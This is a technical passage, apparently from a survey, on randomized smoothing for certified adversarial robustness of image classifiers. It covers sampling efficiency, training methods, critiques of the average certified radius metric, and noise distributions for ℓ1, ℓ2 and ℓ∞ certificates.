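Drawing 100,000 samples is wasteful for most inputs. Cutting the number to 10,000 reduces the radius by less than 4% if 99% of the votes agree, but by 16% if the vote is unanimous. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) therefore choose the sample size separately for each input. They draw a small pilot sample, compute a rough interval for p_A, and find the smallest sample size that keeps the loss of radius, compared with the full sample size, under a set limit for every p_A in the interval.

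The savings depend on the limit and can be modest. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed this method at 6.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling, and at 110 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 124. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.4% to 39.3%.

Users can save much more computation if they only want to know whether an input is robust at one radius chosen in advance. Certifying a radius of σ requires p_A to be above 84.1%, and 40 unanimous votes are enough to establish that at α = 0.001. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) therefore sample in stages, partly to offset the extra computation of running an ensemble of networks. After each stage, their procedure certifies the radius, stops if success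 looks unlikely, or continues with a much larger sample. If the last stage is inconclusive, it abstains.

Each time a user checks the votes to decide whether to stop early, there is another chance of error. A user who draws 100,000 samples, finds them inconclusive and draws more has already used up the whole failure probability α. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which give an interval for p_A after every sample and guarantee that all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α.

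One version recomputes the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at sample 2ᵏ. These probabilities, α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues. Between updates the old interval remains valid and is based on at least half of the samples drawn so far, so the intervals are only slightly wider than if the sample size had been fixed in advance. A second version, based on the mathematics of betting, is designed for yes-or-no votes.

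In timings by Lin and colleagues, the betting version cut the time from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 124 seconds to 25 on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy. It is probably the best of the sampling methods for saving time, because the guarantee for each input is unchanged. Inputs whose true radius is very close to the chosen one still need very many samples.

Shubham Ugare and colleagues also save samples, but when someone modifies a network that already has certificates. If the old and new networks disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, the new p_A is at least the old one minus ζ. Bounding a small ζ takes few samples. Suppose the old network gave 99% of its 100,000 votes to one class, and the new network gives the same labels as the old one on 1,000 noisy copies. Then ζ is at most 0.007, and the new network gets a radius of 2.10σ, where 1,000 fresh votes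 would certify 1.98σ. The failure probabilities of the bounds on the old p_A and on ζ add up to 0.002.

Emmanouil Seferis and colleagues argued in 2023 and 2024 that small samples are often good enough, and the table of radii supports this. With 99% agreement, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 cuts the computation by a factor of 100 and shrinks the certified radius by about 14%. The radius shrinks by 35% when the vote is unanimous, so small samples suit users who need only moderate radii.

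### Replacing the votes with an estimate

Three methods from 2026 go further and remove most or all of the noisy runs at certification time. They differ in how much of the guarantee they keep.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once and approximates its response to noise by a linear function. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, which the method converts into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the leading class comes first, and puts the Clopper–Pearson bound on that count into the usual radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and on a Raspberry Pi it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary sampling.

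Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't establish the formal guarantee they claim for each input. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. Their theorem on the approximation error applies when the scores vary little, and they don't include that error when computing the radius.

Their own results suggest the error is very large. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 0.8% at radius 0.5, and the new method gave 81.1%. A radius of 0.5 requires the top class to have at least 84% of the vote. If it had that share, 100,000 real votes would easily have confirmed it, so the claimed bound on p_A must be false for most of the images the new method certified. The method therefore gives no guarantee about the smoothed classifier,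 either for each input or on average.

In RRISE, Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, using targets computed from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. Because the surrogate can be overconfident, they compare its top probability with sampled lower bounds on a held-out set and choose a correction δ large enough to cover the excess for all but a set share of those inputs. The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the surrogate's top probability. Certifying an input takes one run of the surrogate. Including the preparation, RRISE takes less computation than drawing 10,000 samples per input once it has certified 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

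This guarantee holds only on average over inputs. In the main experiments, the bound on p_A may be wrong for up to 25% of inputs, and an input whose p_A the surrogate overestimates gets the same false certificate every time. The guarantee also requires inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out set, and an adversary's inputs don't. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, but the system returns the surrogate's answer, which could change within the radius.

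Stricter settings leave little to certify. On CIFAR-100, allowing 5% errors requires δ = 0.57. Since q can't exceed 1, q − δ is always below ½, so no input can have a positive radius. Yet Park and colleagues report the same certified accuracy, 33.91%, at every allowed error rate from 25% to 1%, so that figure was probably computed without the correction.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, more explicitly give up the guarantee for each input. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs and limit how often the proxy approves inputs that fail the full certificate. The smoothing formula then bounds how far an adversary can raise the approval rate, so the guarantee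 also covers perturbed inputs, provided the clean originals resemble the calibration inputs.

For at most 5% of inputs, on average over calibration sets, the proxy approves a prediction that the adversary has changed. If the proxy approves 56% of all inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could therefore be wrong. Within a particular class, it can wrongly approve more than 5% of inputs.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, while the full certificate with 2,000 samples certified 70%. The number of runs fell to 51 per image, 50 of them to choose the label. At radius 0.5 the shares were 29% and 55%, and at 0.75 the ResNet-50 proxy had no result. This is because the correction for the adversary lowers the permitted rate from 5% to 0.08% at σ = 0.5, and 500 calibration inputs are too few to establish a rate that low. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried running the full certificate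 whenever the proxy does not approve an image. This raised the certified share to 72%, but it still took 829 runs per image, and the guarantee still held only on average.

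## 2019 to 2026: training classifiers to withstand the noise

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the top-class probability p_A but does not raise it. Raising p_A requires training the base classifier on noisy inputs, because ordinary networks classify them very badly. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that smoothing is ineffective without noise in training.

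Gaussian noise is usually close to zero in one dimension, but in d dimensions the squares of d independent draws add up, so the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy lies at a distance between 26.6 and 28.8 from the original. Clean and noisy images therefore hardly overlap, and a network trained only on clean images has had no training data from the region where smoothing evaluates it.

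### Gaussian augmentation

Cohen and colleagues simply added noise with the same σ to the training images. Let F(x) be the network's scores for an input x, which are positive and add up to 1, and let F_y(x) be the score of the correct class y. The loss for one training image is

E[−log F_y(x + δ)],

where δ is the noise and E averages over it. This loss is never smaller than −log E[F_y(x + δ)], so lowering it also forces up the correct class's average score under noise, which roughly tracks its share of the vote.

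The certificate holds for any base classifier, so researchers could try any training heuristic. A poor one leads to small certified radii but never to false ones.

### SmoothAdv

Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. For each training image, they search within a distance ε for the point x′ that maximizes

−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)].

On CIFAR-10, they estimate the average from one to eight noisy copies and take up to ten gradient steps. They then add the same noise draws to x′ and train the network to label the results correctly.

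SmoothAdv averages the correct class's scores over the noise before taking the logarithm. The attack that Cohen and colleagues had tried takes the logarithm first, maximizing E[−log F_y(x′ + δ)], so a single confident mistake can dominate the loss. Suppose the correct class scores 0.99 on three noisy copies and 0.000001 on a fourth. The loss is then 3.46, although the correct class wins the vote by three to one. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 0.4 on all four copies, it loses every vote, but the loss is only 0.92. SmoothAdv's objective is 0.30 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, so it is higher at the point where the attack has succeeded.

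On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Each figure is the best of many models trained with different settings. The CIFAR-10 results were higher than the 2019 classifiers' accuracy under actual attack, so even a perfect certificate for those classifiers could not have matched them. Pre-training on ImageNet or adding unlabelled images raised CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 58% to about 63%, but hardly changed the results beyond radius 1.

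SmoothAdv is slow to train. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) reports a training time of 83 hours on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for Gaussian augmentation.

### Enlarging the radius without an attack

Zhai and colleagues' own method, MACER, puts the certified radius into the loss. Write F̄ for the average of the scores over 16 noisy copies, and F̄_B for the highest average among the wrong classes. The loss is

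−log F̄_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(F̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(F̄_B).

Here σξ/2 is the usual radius, computed from average scores instead of vote shares because vote counts have no usable gradient. The second term applies only to images that the averaged scores classify correctly. Raising its weight λ favors larger radii at the expense of accuracy when there is no adversary. The cutoff γ is needed because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1. With γ = 8, increasing a radius beyond 4σ no longer reduces the loss. This limit is slightly above the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

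Training took 62 hours on CIFAR-10 and 118 hours on ImageNet, compared with 193 hours on ImageNet for SmoothAdv. To compare methods whose accuracy curves cross, Zhai and colleagues introduced the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong predictions as zero. They reported a higher ACR than SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. But their code tested only 500 consecutive CIFAR-10 images, as Jeong and Shin (2020) found in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. On the full test set, the best SmoothAdv models had a higher ACR at every noise level, for example 0.717 compared with 0.691 at σ = 0.5.

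Jeong and Shin's method starts from the observation that if the scores were the same for every noise draw, p_A would be 1. They therefore penalize disagreement between each noisy prediction and the average prediction:

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ · E[−Σ_c F̄_c(x) log F_c(x + δ)],

where the sum runs over all classes c. The penalty pulls the predictions together and also makes the average more decisive. Two noisy copies per image are enough, and there is no attack to run. On their hardware, training took 8.7 hours, compared with 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv, and the ACR at σ = 0.5 was 0.737, higher than either.

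The penalty does not depend on the correct label. When Jeong and Shin made λ very large on MNIST, they often got classifiers that had the largest possible certified radius on every input but were no more accurate than chance.

### SmoothMix and CAT-RS

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, found that a smoothed classifier was on average more confident in a wrong class at adversarial points near an image than in the correct class at the image itself. With σ = 0.5, the correct class received an average of 66% of the vote on clean CIFAR-10 test images, while the strongest wrong class received an average of 82% at adversarial points within a distance of 5. Such a point has a large certified radius, which leaves less room for the certified region around the original image. Some of these points don't clearly show any class.

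SmoothMix runs an attack with no fixed limit on distance until it reaches such a point x̃. It then trains on mixtures of x and x̃ with the following inputs and targets:

- input: (1 − t)x + t·x̃
- target: (1 − t)F̄(x) + t·(1/C, …, 1/C)

C is the number of classes, and t is a random number between 0 and ½. The total loss is the Gaussian loss plus a weighted cross-entropy between this target and the scores on noisy copies of the mixture. This trains the network to give less confident scores as the input moves toward x̃. The mixtures go at most halfway to x̃ because x̃ sometimes still looks like the original class.

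CAT-RS, the method of *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), uses different losses for easy and hard images. It estimates how often the network labels noisy copies of a training image correctly. If the network is seldom right, CAT-RS averages the loss over only the copies with the lowest losses. If the network labels every copy correctly, CAT-RS adds a penalty at the worst noise that a short attack can find near the sampled noise. The gain was clearest at σ = 1.0, where images differ most in difficulty.

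### Ensembles

Horváth and colleagues leave the loss alone and average the scores of several networks. Their argument concerns the margin, which is the correct class's score minus its strongest rival's. Suppose each network's margin has mean m and variance s² under the noise, and the margins of any two networks have correlation ρ. The average of k networks still has mean m, but its variance is

s²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

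If the margin is roughly Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation v, then p_A = Φ(m/v) and the certified radius is σm/v. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between networks, averaging ten of them reduces the variance to 55% and enlarges the radius by 35%. Adding more networks can't raise that gain above 41%, and each one must be run on every noisy copy. If m is negative, averaging reduces the correct class's share. Ensembles therefore mostly help with images that the individual networks already tend to get right.

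### What the losses achieved

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the single-network methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. The table gives their certified accuracies in per cent at σ = 0.5. Other approaches have since surpassed these results at small radii.

| Training | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
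| Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0.680 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |

The methods that followed SmoothAdv barely changed the results at radius 0.5. They improved the results at large radii, but usually lost some accuracy when there was no adversary.

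Part of the apparent progress also came from a weak baseline. Sun and colleagues trained the Gaussian model on four noisy copies of each image, as is standard for the newer methods. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, its certified accuracy was 50.0%, compared with the 42.2% Jeong and Shin had listed. SmoothAdv's 57.0% is still better, but its lead is about half as large.

According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), the best results at small radii now come from cleaning the noisy image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Sun, Mao and Vechev improve on this by choosing the noise level for each input. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) add a penalty to the training loss for correlations between a network's outputs under Gaussian noise. This keeps down the spectral norms of the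 network's weight matrices (the most each can stretch an input), which appear in their bounds on both test error and certified radius.

### The case against average certified radius

The 2024 critique by Sun and colleagues begins with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Its vote is always unanimous, so only the number of samples limits its certified radius, which grows without bound as more are drawn. Because the classifier is correct on images of that class, its ACR also grows without bound.

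With ten classes, this problem is only theoretical. At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the constant classifier would have an ACR of about 0.19 on CIFAR-10, and it would need more than 10²⁹ samples to match Gaussian training. The problem matters in practice when there are two equally common classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input and is always right. At σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909) and beyond. At 100,000 samples its ACR is 1.9, while the accurate classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

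The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.45 on a hard image adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues then checked whether this had influenced the training methods. Compared with Gaussian training, the newer methods left more CIFAR-10 images with p_A near 1 and more with p_A near 0. As a rough measure of how much each method emphasized easy images (p_A above ½) over hard ones, they took the ratio of the average gradient sizes from the two groups. It was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

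In their most telling experiment, they deliberately trained for a high ACR. Partway through Gaussian training, they discarded the images with low p_A, sampled the remaining images with larger certified radii more often, and used an attack to find noise that still fooled the network on easy images. At σ = 1.0, they discarded 42% of the training set and reached an ACR of 0.844, against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, their ACR of 0.760 was also the highest, but their accuracy at radius 0 was the lowest, at 59.3%.

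At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images alone left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged (81.2%, compared with 81.3% without discarding) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy at radius 0 came from the adversarial noise, which alone lowered it to 76.7%.

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR, one of which is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, provided everyone uses the same number of samples. The training methods still do well by this measure, so much of the progress was real, even though the critique discredits ACR as a way to rank methods. In their own CIFAR-10 results, CAT-RS beats Gaussian training at every positive radius listed, for example by 58.8% to 50.0% at radius 0.5 and by 27.1% to 13.1% at 1.5.

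If sample sizes differ, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many samples. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy with fewer samples without running the network. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of about 0.81, so the certified accuracy is read off as the share of images above that value. One model is better than another in every setting only if it has the larger share above every threshold from ½ upwards, and often neither model does.

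### Shrinking regions and unequal losses

Some of the accuracy loss comes from smoothing itself. Suppose the base classifier returns class A inside a ball of radius 10 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, and class B everywhere else. The noise has a length of about 55σ, so once σ exceeds 0.18, most noisy copies of any point, even the ball's centre, fall outside the ball. The smoothed classifier then never returns A, although the centre is a distance of 10 from the base classifier's boundary.

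*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect for bounded regions and for cones. Narrower cones disappear at lower noise levels. As σ increases, the certified radius of a point first rises, then falls to zero as its region disappears. In the paper's experiments, the average radius peaked between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

The damage is uneven, because classes with small or narrow regions lose parts of them to neighbouring classes. The same paper argues that training on noise does not necessarily repair this. For example, say class B has one training image, at 0 on a line, class A has two, at −1 and 1, and σ = 1. At every point on the line, noisy copies of the two A images together outnumber noisy copies of the B image, by 1.21 to 1 at 0 and by more elsewhere. The network with the lowest Gaussian training loss therefore returns A everywhere, and B's accuracy is zero. But a base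 classifier that returned B between −0.8 and 0.8 would give B 58% of the vote at 0 and A 62% at −1 and 1, so the smoothed classifier would get all three images right. Gaussian training does not find this solution because it minimizes the average error on noisy copies, while the smoothed classifier needs only a majority of correct votes at each image.

A better loss could fix that example, though B's certified radius would be only 0.19. Gao and colleagues describe a more general limit. Above a noise threshold that depends on the training images, training with noise can no longer fit some labellings of those images that the same network could fit without noise. This reduces overfitting, the gap between training and test accuracy. In their experiments with randomly labelled data, more noise narrowed that gap but also considerably lowered accuracy, both with and without an adversary.

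## 2019 to 2021: noise distributions for other norms

Better training raises p_A, but the noise determines how large a radius a given p_A certifies, and against which changes. Cohen and colleagues had worked this out only for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 changes. Their radius also holds for ℓ1, because a change's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, but an ℓ1 limit of the same size allows far fewer changes. A change with an ℓ1 norm of 1.0 can alter 255 colour values by one level each, compared with 65,025 for an ℓ2 norm of 1.0. Noise chosen for the smaller set of changes might certify a larger radius, so researchers soon asked whether each norm has a noise distribution that suits it best.

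### From any noise to a certificate

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) defines a general tool, the growth function, for any noise distribution. Noisy copies of an input x land in a given region with some probability p, and this probability can change when an adversary moves x by v. The growth function G(p, v) is the highest new probability among all regions whose original probability is p.

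Together, the wrong classes start with a share of 1 − p_A. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer if

G(1 − p_A, v) < ½ for every change v that the adversary may make.

For Gaussian noise, G(p, v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), where r is the ℓ2 length of v, and the condition reduces to r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For other noise, the Neyman–Pearson lemma still implies that the worst region consists of the points where the density rises by the largest factor. But that region is usually not a half-space, and its probability can be hard to compute.

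### Uniform and Laplace noise

Uniform noise is easy to analyze. Suppose we add an independent uniform draw between −λ and λ to each number in the input. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and the noisy copies of x + v fill the same cube shifted by v. Where the cubes overlap, the two densities are equal and the adversary gains nothing. Noisy copies of x never land in the rest of the shifted cube, so the base classifier could misclassify every point there without lowering p_A.

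A noisy copy of x + v lands in that dangerous part if at least one of its numbers falls outside the original range. For number i, the probability of this is |v_i|/(2λ), and the probability that it happens to any number is at most the sum of these, ‖v‖₁/(2λ), where ‖v‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of v. The top class therefore keeps a share of at least p_A − ‖v‖₁/(2λ), which is above ½ whenever

‖v‖₁ < 2λ(p_A − ½).

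Guang-He Lee and colleagues proved this certificate in 2019. With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.8. The radius can't exceed λ even when the vote is unanimous, because changing one input coordinate by more than λ moves most of the cube outside the region it originally covered.

Jiaye Teng and colleagues derived the certificate for Laplace noise in the same year. The density of this noise is proportional to e^(−|z|/λ) in each coordinate, so shifting it by v multiplies the density at any point by at most e^(‖v‖₁/λ). The wrong classes' share can grow by no more than the same factor, and it stays below ½ as long as

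‖v‖₁ < −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)).

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the top class's guaranteed share at every distance, which implies the same radius. Beyond that radius, the guaranteed share after an ℓ1 change of size r is e^(−r/λ)/(4(1 − p_A)), which decays exponentially with r.

Yang and colleagues found one rule that covers both results. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, with a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, the ℓ1 radius is the value that one coordinate's noise stays below with probability p_A. The radius is tight, and the worst change puts the whole budget into a single number. For noise with the same standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the rule gives these ℓ1 radii:

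| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.16σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 0.65σ | 1.04σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.14σ | 1.39σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.77σ | 1.70σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 4.39σ | 1.73σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a p_A of about 0.93, and the smallest when p_A is very close to 1. Based on this table alone, Laplace noise looks better for easy images.

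But the table leaves out how accurately a classifier can label noisy images, and uniform noise has a large advantage there. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 numbers, their clouds of noisy copies overlap by about 0.6% under Gaussian noise with σ = 1, but only by a fraction of about 10⁻³⁹ under uniform noise with the same σ. Uniform noise hides a change to one pixel, but it hardly hides a difference spread over the whole image, and images of different objects usually differ in that way. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) reports a replication in which a CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 78.7% under uniform noise with σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian classifier had 47% at the same σ, though with a different network. A defender can therefore use a much larger σ with uniform noise, which more than makes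 up for the cap on its radius.

### Two general methods

Yang and colleagues wanted to test many more distributions without deriving a new proof for each. They developed two methods that together gave certified radii for more than a dozen families of noise.

Their level set method computes the growth function exactly. A level set contains all the points where the noise has the same density, such as a sphere for Gaussian noise. The method finds the part of each level set that belongs to the worst region and adds up these parts over all densities. It does this in advance for a list of radii and records in a table, for each radius, the smallest starting share from which the wrong classes could reach ½. Certifying an image then only requires looking up 1 − p_A in the table. The method works when the level sets are very symmetric, as spheres and cubes are, but the geometry is too difficult for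 most other shapes.

The differential method considers only very small changes. Let s(p) be the fastest rate at which any region with probability p can gain probability, per unit of change in the input. The wrong classes have to get from 1 − p_A to ½, and at each point on the way they can gain no faster than s(p). The adversary therefore needs a change of at least

R = ∫ dp/s(p), with p running from 1 − p_A to ½.

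The differential method generalizes the Lipschitz proof by Salman and colleagues. For Gaussian noise, s(p) is the slope φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ from that proof. The method can underestimate the radius because the region that grows fastest may differ from one step to the next, while a real base classifier has one fixed region. In practice the underestimate was negligible. Where both methods applied, they gave almost identical radii for inputs as large as CIFAR-10 images.

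For example, suppose the noise z has density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the d coordinates of z. The density's level sets are the surfaces of cubes. Against an ℓ1 adversary, it is enough to consider a small step along one coordinate, say coordinate 1.

- The step changes the density only at points where coordinate 1 is the largest in absolute value. By symmetry, these points have a total probability of 1/d.
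- At half of them, with probability 1/(2d), the density rises at a rate of 1/λ. At the other half it falls.
- The region that gains fastest contains all the points where the density rises and none where it falls. It gains at the rate s(p) = 1/(2dλ), for any p between 1/(2d) and 1 − 1/(2d).

Since s(p) is constant over this range, the integral is R = 2dλ(p_A − ½). At a fixed σ, λ has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, so the factor d does not make the radius larger for high-dimensional inputs. For CIFAR-10, the radius is 3.462σ(p_A − ½), compared with 3.464σ(p_A − ½) for uniform noise. Yang and colleagues observed more generally that, in high dimensions, distributions that concentrate around the same level set have nearly the same radii. The radius therefore depends much more on the shape of the level sets than on how the density falls off.

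### Wulff crystals

If the noise is uniform on a solid S with a volume of 1 and the adversary shifts S by a small step, the shifted copy covers a thin layer outside the original. The volume of this layer is the length of the step times the area of the shadow that S casts in that direction. The most probability that the wrong classes can gain equals this volume. A good shape for the noise therefore has small shadows in the directions in which the adversary can move furthest.

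An ℓ1 adversary moves furthest along a single axis. The cube is better against this adversary because its shadow along each axis is smaller than the ball's. A cube of volume 1 has a shadow of area 1 along each axis, while a ball of the same volume has a shadow of area 1.21 in three dimensions and about 1.65 in 3,072. The ball is better against an ℓ2 adversary, which can move equally far in every direction, including along the cube's diagonal. In 3,072 dimensions, the cube's shadow along its diagonal has an area of about 55, compared with about 1.65 for the ball.

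Yang and colleagues proved that the best solid in each case is a Wulff crystal, the shape with the least surface energy for its volume. It is named after George Wulff, a Russian physicist who described the equilibrium shapes of crystals in 1901. The Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 changes and a ball for ℓ2 changes.

Against ℓ∞ changes, the optimal shape for the noise's level sets is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. In higher dimensions it has no simpler description than the sum of all the vectors whose entries are 1 or −1, and sampling from it is hard. A ball approximates it, and the approximation improves as the dimension grows. For a step of size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm in 3,072 dimensions, the worst gain is about 91 for the ball and 3,072 for the cube. On CIFAR-10, noise with spherical level sets certified more against ℓ∞ changes than noise based on cubes or ℓ1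 balls.

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) addressed the same question by comparing the amount of noise each distribution needs with a lower bound on the amount any distribution would need. It also found Gaussian noise appropriate for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and described the ℓ∞ result as surprising. Gaussian noise still certifies only a small ℓ∞ radius for high-dimensional inputs, because that radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. Impossibility proofs from 2020 show that no noise distribution can do much better using p_A alone.

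The optimality theorem compares only distributions whose level sets enclose equal volumes, and it covers only inputs whose top class has probability barely above ½. For such inputs the adversary needs only a tiny change, so the thin-layer argument is enough. The theorem does not apply to an image with p_A = 0.99, for which the table of radii gives Laplace noise a much larger radius than uniform noise at equal σ. The case for cubes on ordinary images is therefore mostly experimental.

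A defender also has to choose one noise distribution without knowing which norm the adversary will use. Cubic noise, for example, protects very poorly against small changes spread over a whole image. To address this conflict between norms, *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* aims to improve the certificates for several of them at once.

### Results against ℓ1 changes

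Yang and colleagues trained classifiers at a range of noise levels for each distribution and took the best certified accuracy at each radius, with 100,000 samples per image. The ImageNet results, in per cent, were:

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| Uniform noise | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| Uniform noise with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

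Stability training, which Li and colleagues had introduced to smoothing, also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and noisy versions of an image. It accounts for more than half of the gain at radius 4.0, but even without it, uniform noise beats Laplace noise at every radius. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, with 59% for uniform noise against 39% for Laplace noise at radius 1.0, and 18% against 3% at radius 4.0.

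The other distributions with cubic level sets only matched uniform noise, as their nearly equal radii would suggest. Against ℓ2 changes, the alternatives with spherical level sets performed about as well as Gaussian noise, so the search for better noise improved results for ℓ1 but not for ℓ2.

### Exact smoothing

Levine and Feizi then removed the sampling from ℓ1 smoothing. Their method draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ and keeps only which side of it a pixel value lies on, rather than adding noise to the value. Suppose the pixel value is 0.3 and λ is at least ½. If the threshold is 0.7, the method replaces the value with 0.35, the midpoint between 0 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.2, the new value is 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1. If the threshold is above 1, every possible pixel value lies below it, so the new value is always 0.5.

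The proof is shorter than the one for uniform noise. Two pixel values that differ by |v_i| get the same replacement unless the threshold falls between them, which has probability |v_i|/(2λ). The probability that at least one pixel gets a different replacement in the two images is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖v‖₁/(2λ). Otherwise, the base classifier receives identical inputs and gives identical answers. So no class's share can change by more than ‖v‖₁/(2λ), the same bound as with uniform noise.

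Adding up probabilities in this way is valid even if the thresholds for different pixels depend on each other, so a single random number can set all of them. Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed offset, chosen once and stored with the classifier, and add the same random number to every offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Because pixel values have only 256 levels, only 2λ × 255 choices of that number matter, and running the network on all of them gives the exact vote. They define σ as λ/√3, to match uniform noise, so the highest noise level they tested, σ = 3.5, takes 3,091 runs of the network.

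Without the offsets, all pixels would share one threshold. At σ = 3.5, that threshold would exceed 1 in 92% of the runs, and the network would receive a plain grey image in each of them.

With additive uniform noise, the ℓ1 certificate can fail if pixels share the same noise. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels and λ = ½, in which the base classifier returns A if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.4 apart in ℓ1 distance, so the certificate would limit the change in the vote for A to 40 percentage points. But adding the same noise to both pixels preserves their difference, which is 0.6 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, so the vote for A drops from 100% to zero.

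With exact votes, the certificate holds with certainty, and the top class can be certified without a majority. The radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up. A class that wins by 40% to 20% gets a radius of 0.2λ, while the standard sampling procedure would abstain.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy from 60.4% to 63.1% at radius 1.0 and from 27.1% to 36.5% at radius 4.0, relative to Levine and Feizi's own replication of uniform noise. Certifying an image at σ = 3.5 took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. The accuracy gain came mainly from eliminating the sampling error at moderate noise levels, while at high noise levels most of it came from how the method represents lost information. Additive noise with a large λ produces a wide range of values that carry no information about the pixel, and the network has to learn to ignore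 them all, whereas with thresholds it only has to learn to ignore the value 0.5.

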